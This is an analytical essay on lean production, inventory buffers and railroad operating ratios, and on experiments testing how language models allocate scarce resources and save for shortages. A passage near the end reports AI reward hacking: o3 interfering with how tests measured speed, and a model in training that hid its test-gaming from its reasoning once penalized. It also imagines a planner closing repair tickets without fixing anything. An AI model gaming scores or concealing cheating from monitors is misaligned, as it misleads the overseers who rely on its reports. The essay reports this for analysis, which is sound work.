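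Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai Nayar (2014) address the question more directly in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*. They used confidential US Census Bureau records to follow the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies after the earthquake. Monthly production figures weren't available, so they used the subsidiaries' exports to other North American countries as a proxy. Output fell immediately, and by roughly the same percentage as imports. Large stocks of parts would have let the subsidiaries keep producing for a while, so their inventories seem to have given them little protection.

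Boehm and colleagues infer that firms thought such disasters were too rare to justify the cost of larger stocks. Their reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the firms judged the risk correctly. Japanese manufacturing took until July to return to its earlier trend, and firms would have needed several months of parts to protect themselves for that long. By comparison, *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* calibrates a simulation to the earthquake and assumes that firms aim to keep about nine days' worth.

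After the earthquake, firms made different choices about how much stock to hold. Durach, Repasky and Wiengarten (2023) found in *Patterns in firms' inventories and flexibility levels* that most manufacturers exposed to the earthquake increased their stocks of raw materials over the following years. But Toyo Keizai's *5 Years after Japan Quake, Improving Auto Supply Chain Hits Limits* reports that many Japanese firms kept their stocks low because holding more seemed wasteful. Renesas, whose chip factory the earthquake had wrecked, said it had not increased its inventories, but the parts maker ZF-TRW increased its stock of some single-supplier parts from three days' worth to six.

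### The pandemic

China's lockdown in early 2020 was a better test, because some foreign firms depended on Chinese parts and similar firms didn't. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) compares such firms in France. Between February and June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell 5.5 percent and their exports 5 percent relative to the others. Exposed firms with relatively large inventories coped better. Buying parts from several countries did not seem to help, perhaps because a firm can't easily replace one specialized part with another quickly.

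Large inventories can also be a burden. Dodd and Liao (2024), in *The role of inventory in firm resilience to the Covid-19 pandemic*, studied 3,429 publicly traded US firms, using the inventories they held before the pandemic. From January to March 2020, at the average growth in Covid-19 cases, a firm with inventories one standard deviation larger had daily stock returns about 0.024 percentage points lower. Customers had stopped buying, and the harm came mainly from unsold finished goods. From May to December, when demand had recovered but supplies were short, larger inventories raised daily returns by about 0.063 percentage points.

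Over the trading days in each period, these effects would add up to a loss of about 1.5 percentage points and a gain of about 11, so firms with more inventory did much better overall in 2020. But Dodd and Liao found that inventories hurt firms after the September 11 attacks and in the 2008 financial crisis, when demand fell. A planner preparing for disruption would need to know which kind to expect.

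A fair test of lean production also has to include ordinary years. In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2023) used news reports and company filings to identify about 185 US manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time production, in a sample of about 2,500 firms from 1971 to 2019. After adoption, firms' inventories fell about 13 percent relative to sales, and sales rose about 9 percent. Adopters also had steadier sales and employment than other firms in the same industry. Ortiz notes that these results aren't purely causal, since firms that expected to benefit were more likely to adopt.

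Adopters did worse when supplies were short. Their sales were 30 to 50 percent more sensitive than other firms' to a rise in the economy's backlog of unfilled orders. Ortiz also found that when severe weather hit near a supplier's headquarters, adopters' sales fell by about 8.6 percent more than those of the same supplier's other customers that year. But this comparison covers only 172 firms, and a looser one with 349 firms gave a difference of 2.5 percent, which could easily be chance.

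To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Ortiz built a model of firms that choose how much stock to hold. In the model, the present economy has 8.8 percent higher profits in normal times than one with the inventory practices of the 1970s and 1980s, but its output falls more than twice as far in a supply shock the size of the pandemic. An earlier version, Ortiz (2022), compared the economy with one that had no just-in-time production and found a fall only about 15 percent deeper. Leaner inventories deepen the fall in both versions, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

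Low stocks may also get too much of the blame. The Lean Enterprise Institute argues that long supply chains explain the shortages better, since just-in-time production works best with suppliers nearby. It notes that US inventories had been rising relative to sales since 2010 and were back to where they had been in 2000. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, inventories rose as imports from China grew, because manufacturers held more stock to insure against slow and erratic shipping. More stock doesn't necessarily mean more slack, because a factory that waits eight weeks for parts has to keep far more of them in stock than one that waits two days.

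### Toyota's chip stocks

Toyota changed its inventory rules after the 2011 earthquake. Its production took four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere. The company estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and listed 500 that needed more protection. Shirouzu reports that Toyota then required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of computer chips, depending on how long replacements took to arrive. A Toyota executive later gave a range of one to four months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Toyota paid for the stocks by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year.

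This made financial sense because chips are cheap compared with the cars that need them. Suppose a carmaker uses $1 million of chips and $20 million of engines a month, and holding stock costs 20 percent of its value a year. Holding four months of chips then costs $0.8 million a year, and holding four months of engines costs $16 million. If running out of either would stop the factory for a month and cost $20 million, the chip stock is worthwhile even if shortages come only once in 25 years, while the engine stock is worthwhile only if they come at least every 15 months. A rule that every part should have the same number of days in stock would therefore leave the carmaker with too few chips or too many engines.

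When chips ran short in early 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and others slowed or suspended some production, while Toyota raised its output for the fiscal year. Toyota's chip stocks were only part of the reason. Fortune (2021) describes a database that maps Toyota's suppliers and their suppliers, which cut the time needed to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota also bought the same kind of part from different suppliers for different models, so it could shift orders if one failed. And it had made chips itself for three decades, so its engineers understood what could go wrong.

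The protection ran out later that year. DW's *Toyota cuts production amid chip shortage, COVID* (2021) reports that in August, Toyota announced a 40 percent cut to its planned global production for September. Toyota was the last major carmaker to make such cuts, and it kept its target for the year (Rappler, 2021). Toyota's *Adjustments to Domestic Production in October (as of September 17)* (2021) lists suspensions on 27 of its 28 Japanese production lines at some point in October, which the company attributed to a parts shortage after Covid-19 spread in Southeast Asia. Much as in highly optimized tolerance, Toyota had prepared well for one kind of shortage but remained vulnerable to others.

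Toyota's spokesman called the chip stocks "a classic lean solution," which fits the company's stated reason for keeping stocks small. The earthquake exposed a bottleneck, and Toyota added stock where a shortage would do the most damage.

### Running a railroad by its operating ratio

North American freight railroads have made a similar change on a much larger scale. Precision scheduled railroading (PSR) has no single definition, but railroads use the term for running fewer, longer trains to a tighter plan, with less equipment and fewer staff. The railroad executive E. Hunter Harrison developed it, and the first large railroad adopted it in 1998. By 2019, all of the seven largest except BNSF had adopted it. *Freight Rail* (2022), a study for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the fullest public account of the results.

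Investors judge railroads largely by the *operating ratio*, which is operating expenses divided by operating revenue. A lower ratio means the railroad keeps more of each dollar of revenue as profit. Several railroads aimed for 60 percent. The average for the seven fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2021, while their combined revenue after operating expenses rose from almost $18 billion to more than $28 billion. But the ratio was 88 percent in 1990, before any railroad had adopted PSR, and had already fallen to 73 percent by 2011, so PSR can't explain the whole trend.

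| Seven largest US freight railroads | Change, 2011–2021 |
|---|---|
| Freight carried (tons × miles) | −11% |
| All employees | −28% |
| Equipment maintenance employees | −40% |
| Train crews | −27% |
| Track and structure maintenance employees | −21.5% |
| Locomotives in service | −5% |
| Railcars owned or leased by the railroads | −32% |

Equipment maintenance lost a larger share of its staff than any other category. Some of these cuts were reasonable, since the railroads had fewer cars to maintain, partly because shippers owned more of them. But the number of maintenance employees per locomotive fell by more than a third. CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut their total staff by 39 percent and BNSF by 9 percent, while two railroads made no overall cuts.

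The railroads gave up slack but carried less freight, so they weren't trading slack for throughput. Freight fell partly because power plants were burning less coal and the pandemic reduced demand, but the operating ratio can itself discourage throughput. Suppose a railroad has $100 million in revenue and $62 million in expenses, and one group of customers brings in $10 million and costs $8 million to serve. Dropping these customers reduces profit by $2 million but improves the ratio from 62 to 60 percent. A solver that minimized the ratio would therefore turn away profitable freight. It would also get rid of any locomotive that wasn't earning revenue this week, including those the railroad would need after a storm.

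A railroad can also improve its operating ratio by moving costs to its customers. Some railroads reduced the time customers had to unload cars before owing a fee. They said this encouraged customers to return cars sooner, and it probably did. But a shipper that used to get deliveries five days a week might now get the same number of cars in two, and if its yard is too small to unload them at once, it pays for the delay. Some customers told GAO that railroads had charged them for delays the railroads themselves had caused. The fee counts as revenue, so it lowers the operating ratio even though the cars are idle.

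In its letter asking for the study, the House Transportation Committee (2021) said that railroads appeared to be cutting costs "in pursuit of lower operating ratios for short-term revenue gains." But Green and Miller, in a report for the Mineta Transportation Institute, say that railroads using PSR have seen benefits in both profits and reliable arrival times, because each shipment gets a plan for its whole journey rather than only a place on the next train.

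### Service when demand returned

Railroads laid off workers early in the pandemic, when demand for freight fell. Demand surged in mid-2020, and many of the workers didn't return. By the spring of 2022, service was poor enough for the Surface Transportation Board (STB), which regulates the railroads' rates and service, to hold hearings. An investment analyst testified that a railroad may run smoothly with few spare crews until an unexpected event, such as bad weather or a loss of staff, slows the whole network. The queueing model would predict this for a system at very high utilization.

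The STB ordered four railroads to submit recovery plans and report their progress every two weeks. It then told them to correct deficiencies in the plans, and in October extended the reporting until May 2023. STB officials said the plans revealed more delays and unreliable service than the board's regular data had captured. Those data included average train speed and how long cars sat idle, but shippers complained that these didn't show whether the railroad had collected or delivered their cars on time.

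The damage spread to other infrastructure. Coal shippers told GAO that rail delays had left power plants with low stocks of coal in 2021, and one plant switched to natural gas partly for this reason. If both a railroad and the power plant it serves run with little slack, each may be relying on the other to have some. The railroad's operating ratio doesn't include what a coal shortage costs the plant.

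Still, it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from PSR. The STB's detailed data begin only in March 2017, after some railroads had adopted PSR, and show both better and worse periods of service since then. STB officials told GAO that the effect of PSR was unclear, though they thought the pursuit of efficiency might have made it harder for railroads to recover from the pandemic. BNSF, which says it doesn't use PSR, was one of the four railroads that had to submit recovery plans. This suggests the shortage of workers, or lean staffing in general, mattered at least as much as PSR itself.

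The railroads replied that they had adjusted staff to demand, as they always do, and then faced an unusually tight labor market. They also said that PSR was meant to make service more reliable. CSX had serious problems after adopting it in 2017, but by March 2018 the STB noted a marked improvement. A difficult transition doesn't prove that the finished system is fragile, but it also doesn't show how that system would handle a disruption.

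### What the accident data can show

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, found no statistically significant relationship between the dates when railroads adopted PSR and their accident rates, though accidents rose briefly at some locations. FRA officials told GAO that the data from 2011 to 2021 were inconclusive, and that they couldn't separate PSR's effects from those of other changes, such as the pandemic.

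Accident counts are weak evidence of safety, because accidents are too rare to reveal small changes in risk. A railroad that averages 100 derailments a year could easily have 90 one year and 110 the next by chance. A 10 percent increase in risk would be hard to detect in a few years of data, and a change in the risk of a catastrophic accident would be almost impossible to detect.

The usual rate, accidents per million train-miles, also becomes harder to interpret as trains get longer. Suppose a railroad carries the same cars in 70 long trains instead of 100 shorter ones. If broken wheels cause the accidents, the number of accidents stays the same, but the rate rises by 43 percent. If the accidents are collisions with vehicles at road crossings, the number may fall by 30 percent while the rate stays the same. In both cases, the rate makes longer trains look worse than the count does, so railroads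 have reason to object to the rate.

Inspectors and rail workers described problems that might not have caused accidents yet. They said that railroads had postponed maintenance of track and equipment, and some inspectors had seen more defects such as broken wheels. They also said that train conductors were doing safety checks that trained mechanics used to do. At one railroad, according to a union representative, classroom training for new engineers and conductors had fallen from 18 weeks to six. GAO didn't design these interviews to represent the whole industry, and the unions had an interest in opposing job cuts. But the FRA agreed that defects can take time to become dangerous, so the savings would come before the harm, as in the capability trap.

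Railroad representatives said the changes had improved safety or had no effect on it. One railroad said it had invested in technology to operate safely with fewer people. Another admitted that derailments had increased at first but said they later fell below their earlier level as employees got used to the new system. Several argued that fewer trains mean fewer opportunities for accidents in the towns they pass through.

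The FRA audited one railroad in 2021, partly because of its growing share of derailments. It found track defects that could cause more derailments, but concluded that the railroad's programs were largely effective in many respects. Less than two months after GAO published its report, an overheated wheel bearing derailed a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio. Norfolk Southern had cut many staff, but a single accident can't show whether PSR raised the risk.

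### From managers to AI planners

Human managers made all these choices, usually with financial targets that someone else had set. This supports the institutional view, since the same cuts would also have served the objective of a solver set to minimize the same operating ratio. None of the studies compares an AI planner with a manager on the same task, so they can't show which would have kept more slack.

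They also don't show that the managers cut too much for their own companies. Suppose, using Ortiz's estimate as an illustration, that lean production raises a firm's profits by 8.8 percent in every normal year, and that a serious disruption comes one year in 20. The firm would have to lose an extra 1.7 years' worth of profit in the disruption to cancel the gains from the other 19 years. Some firms might lose that much, but many wouldn't, and those firms may have been right to hold less stock even though they regretted it in 2021.

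*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains why competition can keep inventories too low. A firm with spare stock gains sales when its rivals run out, but customers usually don't pay in advance for this protection. In ordinary years, the spare stock only adds to the firm's costs, and the firm may lose business to leaner rivals before a disruption arrives. An AI planner that perfectly served such a firm would therefore also choose too little slack from the public's point of view. Whether that planner counts as biased depends on whether its principal is the shareholders or the people who depend on the firm.

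A policy trained only on quiet years would learn to cut spare crews as an unnecessary expense, just as a solver given data only from mild Texas winters would not choose to insulate a power plant. Managers may also lack experience of disruptions, but they can read about another company's disaster. After the pandemic, Japanese importers raised their stocks of parts and kept them higher, according to a VoxEU column. A trained policy would do this only if someone added disruptions to its training.

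The railroads' trouble with rehiring suggests that a planner's model should include the time needed to train new workers. Suppose demand falls for ten weeks, half the workers a railroad lays off never return, and training a replacement takes 18 weeks. The layoffs save ten weeks' pay per worker but later leave the railroad short an average of nine weeks' work for each worker laid off. They are a mistake if a missing week of work costs much more than a week's pay, as it would if trains stood idle for lack of crews. A solver whose model assumed that trained crews could be hired instantly would lay workers off in every quiet period. If the model included the training delay, the solver could find that keeping them was cheaper.

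## How language models allocate scarce resources

Unlike a solver, a language model may have learned that training a new crew takes months even if nobody includes that in the prompt, but it might not use that knowledge when it plans. Most experiments so far have tested whether models favor output over fairness, and a few have tested whether they save enough for later.

### Output against fairness

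*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models allocate work among 12 workers, which were smaller language models of very different ability. In each of 63 simulations, the allocating model assigned 50 mathematics or reading questions one at a time, and reassigned a question if the worker got it wrong. Each assignment counted as a benefit to the worker, like a paid job, and each correct answer counted as output for the community.

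Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rose with the length of the answers. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means every worker got the same number of tasks. If some workers share the tasks equally and the rest get none, the score is the fraction who got work, so an equal split among three of the 12 workers scores 0.25. Allocators that do well on both measures get a higher combined score.

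| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ranked 1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th, the most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: pick a worker at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: pick whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: pick from the workers with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

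The simple rules at the bottom of the table cast doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. The models gave up a lot of fairness for rather little output. Every model was less fair than random assignment, but even the most efficient model reached only 57 percent of the efficiency of the rule that picked workers by their record. On the combined score, random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the rule favoring whoever had received the fewest tasks beat all 20.

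This is partly because each worker came with a rating of its general ability, and some of the strongest models kept relying on these ratings when the workers' results contradicted them. A maintenance planner with this fault would keep sending crews to the equipment rated least reliable instead of the equipment that was failing.

Comparing each model with itself gives better evidence of a lean toward output. When Shi and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to a single sentence, fairness fell and efficiency rose. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score dropped from 0.59 to 0.45, roughly equivalent to going from seven workers sharing the tasks equally to five or six. This could matter in practice because long reasoning takes time and money, and a utility dispatching crews during a storm would have reason to limit it.

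The wording of the instructions also changed the results. Across ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by about 6. Describing fairness as a value worth holding raised fairness by only 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat. Its fairness score rose from 0.49 to 0.72, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's moved by only 0.05. This gives some support to the case for better specification, since one sentence can shift the balance between fairness and efficiency. But a penalty has a known weight in a solver's formula, whereas the same sentence had very different effects on different models, so a utility would have to retest its instructions whenever it changed models.

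### Lotteries and strict shares

In other experiments, language models lean strongly toward equal treatment. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The models could choose either patient or a random draw. Seven models answered both with and without extended reasoning.

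In an earlier study, about 68 percent of people choosing between two patients gave a kidney to the one without a harmful habit. Models using extended reasoning made that choice 9 percent of the time, and other models did so 25 percent of the time. Most models chose a random draw almost every time. The models agreed with people that the other patient was responsible for the habit, but they rated it as unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis.

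The two patients would have benefited equally from the transplant, so a lottery did not reduce the total benefit. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would give up output for equality. Its results fit one of Shi and colleagues' findings, because in both studies more reasoning was associated with more equal treatment.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people on the same cases. In each case, four pirates divided ten pieces of treasure, and the participant played one of the pirates and judged their own share. The models gave the same answer as the person they were matched with 55 to 67 percent of the time, and the advanced reasoning models agreed with people less often than some smaller models did.

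The models judged fairness more strictly than people did. They usually accepted a division if they didn't prefer anyone else's share to their own, but most rejected the looser standards that people accepted about half the time. The models made more than 80 percent of the swaps that would have left both pirates at least as well off, while people made fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, although a substantial fraction of people did.

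A planner has no share of its own to defend, so these results provide little evidence about how a model would divide crew hours between districts. Han and colleagues' more useful finding is that the standard a model applies depends on what it is asked to decide. They examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal split or with the other shares, but when asked whether to keep or swap it, they mostly considered their own gain. A model might therefore apply a different standard of fairness when a utility asks whether this week's schedule is acceptable than when it asks which job to do first, even if the jobs are the same.

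### Risk that appears on the page

A planner who dislikes risk should want spare capacity because it reduces the chance of disaster, though it also slightly reduces average output. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much risk 12 models would accept when nobody told them how much to take. The models chose between investments described only by their expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. For example, one investment might offer 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. All 12 models were risk averse, though some were much more so than others.

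The strength of their preferences depended on irrelevant details. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change it, and so could adding a third option that was worse in every way. To see why this matters only sometimes, it helps to know how a model picks an answer. It gives every possible next word a score, and if option A's score exceeds option B's by *g*, then at the usual setting A's probability in a choice between the two is

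1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

Suppose adding a useless third option lowers the gap between A and B by 1. If the gap was 2, the probability of choosing A over B falls from 88 to 73 percent, and A is still the clear favorite. If the gap was only 0.2, the probability falls from 55 to 31 percent and the preference reverses. Buchanan and Foster found that models usually kept the same ranking and were unstable mainly in close decisions. Whether to service a transformer this year or next is often a close decision.

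The investment experiment shows that models avoid risk when it is listed next to the return. If that risk aversion carried over to power grids, it would be evidence against a preference for throughput. But a list of open jobs rarely includes the chance of a blackout, so a planner would have to identify the risk itself, which is much harder than avoiding a risk it has been shown.

### Total benefit and countable output

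Even if models were proven to prefer total benefit, that wouldn't show that they favor what is easy to measure. Suppose a repair crew has one free week and can do one of three jobs. The figures are in the same units of benefit to customers.

| Job | Benefit visible in this quarter's report | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 50 new homes | 50 | 50 |
| Service old circuit breakers | 0 | 70 |
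| Repair the worst-served street | 10 | 30 |

In this example, a thorough utilitarian planner would service the breakers, a maintenance task, because that produces the greatest total benefit. A planner that wants the best quarterly report would connect the homes, and one that puts the worst-off first would repair the street.

Shi and colleagues' benchmark can't distinguish the first two planners, because the output it measured was the community's entire benefit. Fairness was just as easy to measure, and the allocator received updated figures for both after every assignment, so a model that chose efficiency over fairness didn't thereby show a preference for what is easier to measure. An experiment to show that preference would have to keep each job's benefit fixed and change only whether that benefit appears in the report.

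### Running a factory

In *Factory-simulator*, Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna (2026) simulated an electronics factory in which parts, storage, repairs and late deliveries all affect the same accounts. In November 2026, they connected it to OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra, set to low reasoning effort. The model filled three roles in turn, drafting a plan, reviewing the purchases and correcting the final list of decisions. The table compares the model's three long runs of 52 periods each with a solver that replanned every period using the same kind of information. In the outage, one supplier delivered nothing and another couldn't sell one type of chip for 32 periods, with four periods' warning.

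| Run | Units delivered on time | Profit | Final cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady market, language model | 21.7% | 552,071 | 361,310 |
| Steady market, solver | 65.9% | 868,970 | 679,675 |
| Chip outage, language model, first run | 18.1% | 203,627 | −15,503 |
| Chip outage, language model, second run | 15.1% | −7,945 | −119,243 |
| Chip outage, solver | 36.7% | 179,459 | −35,285 |

The first outage run ended with a profit but negative cash because profit included 211,964 that customers still owed. The solver also ended the outage with negative cash, and its deficit was larger, so the outage is a likelier explanation for the shortfall than a planner that put reported profit ahead of keeping cash in reserve.

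The same run shipped 55 percent of the units ordered, compared with the solver's 45 percent, but delivered half as many on time as the solver did. That could suggest a preference for volume over dependable service. The second run, with the same factory, outage and instructions, shipped only 42 percent. The two runs' profits differed by about 211,600, more than either differed from the solver's. With this much variation, a handful of runs can't establish a consistent preference either way. The comparison covers profits and deliveries but not repairs, so it doesn't show whether the model neglected its machines.

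Wodecki and colleagues ran a smaller example, using only solvers, that could serve as a model for testing slack. A factory must deliver 40 monitors over ten periods, but it can't buy chips in periods 3 to 6. Both solvers were warned of this in period 1. One valued stock left at the end of its planning window at 1.01 times the cost of replacing it, and it delivered 28 monitors on time and earned 1,131. The other was identical except that it valued leftover stock at 1.2 times replacement cost, and it delivered all 40 on time and earned 1,732. Whether the planner prepared for the shortage depended on a small change in one assumption, as it did with the credit for a well-serviced transformer at the end of a four-year plan.

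Without the warning, the first solver normally delivered 24 monitors, but it delivered all 40 when storage was free. Buying 16 chips and buying 80 scored the same in its formula, and by luck it bought 80 just before the shortage. Charging 0.0001 per chip per period for storage was enough to change its plan and bring deliveries back down to 24.

### Draining a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models protect capacity they will need later. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user that had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 at night, which left the group 11 kWh short each round. They could draw the shortfall from a shared reserve, cut some of their own demand, or buy power from the utility when the reserve fell short.

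The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled like a fish population, gaining *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round, where *S* is the energy stored, *K* is the capacity and *r* is the refill rate. The gain peaks at *rK*/4 when the reserve is half full and falls to zero as it empties. Heavy use and deep discharge could also reduce the capacity.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times at every level of scarcity and changing only the refill rate. They instructed each agent to keep its own service going for as long as the run lasted. They also warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but didn't ask any agent to preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they weren't told that the run would last 24 rounds.

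For comparison, they calculated what self-interested users would do if each round counted 5 or 10 percent less than the one before. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was at the end of each round, on average, as a percentage of the half-full level.

| Demand divided by fastest refill | Language models | Calculated users, 5% discount | Calculated users, 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
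| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | under 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 13–36% | 0 | 36% |
| 1.2 | 39–58% | 0 | 58% |

Avoiding this required a small sacrifice. In the scarcest condition, the reserve could refill by at most 9.17 kWh a round, so the group had to do without 1.83 kWh each round, or less than 5 percent of its nighttime demand. If the agents drew the full 11 kWh every round, the reserve would be empty by the tenth round even if its capacity didn't shrink. It would then hardly refill, and the group would be short the whole 11 kWh in each later round.

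This is the best evidence so far that scarcity makes neglect of the future worse. The shortfall was essentially zero while refilling could keep up with demand, and it grew as the reserve became scarcer. A patient planner would have kept it at zero throughout. A utility that tested such a system only in easy conditions would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, a planner can drop a maintenance floor without anyone noticing while crew hours are plentiful.

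But this setup has four self-interested users instead of a single planner. When one of them saves a kilowatt-hour, the other three can use it, so some of the overuse may come from competition rather than shortsightedness. The calculated users faced the same competition and still preserved the reserve at a 5 percent discount, which suggests that competition isn't the only cause. At 10 percent, they drained it about as badly as the worst of the models did. The instructions never said how much weight to give later rounds, so it's hard to say that the weight implied by the models' choices went against the principal's wishes, except that the models had been told to keep the service going. Putting a single model in charge of all four users would help separate the effects of competition from those of shortsightedness.

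### Saving for a shortage

The energy experiment follows a line of work that began with GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource. Most groups exhausted it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let groups write their own rules as short computer programs and vote on them. Five agents shared a lake for 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. An agent starved if its catch and savings fell below seven units.

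Rehm tested eight models five times each. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100, nobody starved in 52.5 percent of groups without rule-making and 75 percent of groups with it. In a harder version, capacity fell to 65, and the lake could sustain catches of 50, 42.5 and 35 units in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the other nine. The total, 420 units, is exactly what five agents need over 12 rounds. To survive, they had to save 22.5 units in the first two rounds and use 2.5 of them in each of the last nine.

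Only two of the 40 groups managed this without anyone starving, and rule-making made no difference. On average, the groups took more than the lake could sustain in over half the rounds. Their choice was similar to a utility's choice between delivering more now and keeping a reserve. But a group that saved diligently and wasted a single unit would still lose a member, so the low success rate doesn't show that the models never tried to save.

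Other groups started with a reserve of 100 units, but in their version capacity fell to 56, which left the lake about 40 units short over the whole run. The reserve was more than twice the shortfall, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. The share of groups in which nobody starved rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded, as did three of five for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. No group from the other five models did. Differences this large between models are hard to reconcile with a tendency that all language models share.

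Extended reasoning also raised the figure to 27.5 percent, but every successful group had expelled members so that the rest could live on what the lake provided. If a planner were judged only by whether anyone starved, the two solutions would score the same.

Rehm also varied when a law expelling a member would take effect. Agents approved it 8 percent of the time when the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the member, and 55 percent of the time when it would happen later. Approval of an immediate expulsion rose only to 15 percent when the ballot left out the name. Two-thirds of voters in the delayed case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Postponing maintenance also shifts harm into the future, but the comparison is loose because the delayed law would expel someone only if conditions worsened, and voters could reasonably hope that wouldn't happen.

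None of these experiments isolates the choice between producing more now and paying for maintenance, stock or backup capacity. The factory experiment includes all of these but mixes them with pricing, purchasing and shipping. In the energy experiment, users can wear out their reserve but can't pay a crew to repair it. In the lake game, the agents can see a number for everything that matters, so the game tests whether they save but not whether they neglect things that are hard to measure.

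### What training could add

A language model first learns from a large amount of text, including maintenance manuals, safety codes and accident reports, and very little of that text recommends skipping maintenance. If models learn from what engineers recommend in writing rather than what their budgets allow, an AI planner could prioritize maintenance more than the managers it replaces did.

Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study gives some indirect support for this. The models assigned patients much less blame if they had had no way to learn about the risks, as textbook medical ethics would recommend, while people's judgments hardly changed. But a model that gives the textbook answer in medical ethics may still postpone the breaker inspections when 200 families are waiting for power.

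Later training may have the opposite effect. Developers improve models by rewarding them on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Such tasks are hard to build for maintenance that prevents a failure ten years later. A model trained on thousands of scored tasks might learn to look for whatever the score measures.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimizing a score can go wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model is a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers against a small one, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed

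*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants. This peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe.

More recent models have gamed scores that programs compute exactly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for instance by interfering with how a test measured speed. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model in training learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalized it for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it stopped writing about it but often kept cheating. A planner trained on the number of repair tickets closed could learn to close tickets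 without fixing anything.

These results come from tasks that included a score, so they don't show whether models would behave the same way in a planning job described in words. Shi and colleagues' figures allow one limited comparison. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base as DeepSeek-V3 but trained it much more on problems with checkable answers. If that training made the model favor output, R1 should have been less fair and more efficient than V3. It was less fair (0.52 against 0.59) but also less efficient (46 against 54). The two models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a preference for output.

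Training on human ratings may also encourage models to choose lotteries. Hosseini and colleagues think it plausible that raters penalize answers that look discriminatory. They doubt that this fully explains the preference for lotteries, because the models also gave reasons for thinking the alternative unfair, and the preference did not weaken with more reasoning.

A model's owner can also deliberately change its defaults. Buchanan and Foster trained an openly available model toward several chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. Han and colleagues had much less success with fairness when they trained two models on people's judgments about the treasure. One model mostly learned to give the most common answer, whether or not the division was fair, and the other's accuracy on the questions about swapping fell by more than 40 percent.

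Buchanan and Foster had a formula for the preference they wanted, while Han and colleagues had only a small set of judgments from people who disagreed with each other. A utility would probably face the same difference, since it could much more easily train a planner to treat each lost megawatt-hour as a cost of $35,000 than to share outages fairly between neighborhoods. Even if the training worked as intended, the planner could then favor what is easy to measure, because its owner only knew how to teach it values that had a formula.

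## What AI tools for power grids are asked to improve

Utilities and grid operators already use AI to plan around physical shortages, because developers want data centers connected to power sooner than anyone can connect them. By April 2026, companies had applied to connect 445.8 gigawatts (GW) of large loads, such as data centers and factories, to the main Texas grid by 2033. Only 5.9 GW was running, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026) reports that data centers made up almost 90 percent of the queue in June.

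The best-known tools shorten the process of connecting new power plants and large customers to the grid. Others help utilities decide which equipment to inspect or replace. Engineers and regulators still make the final decisions.

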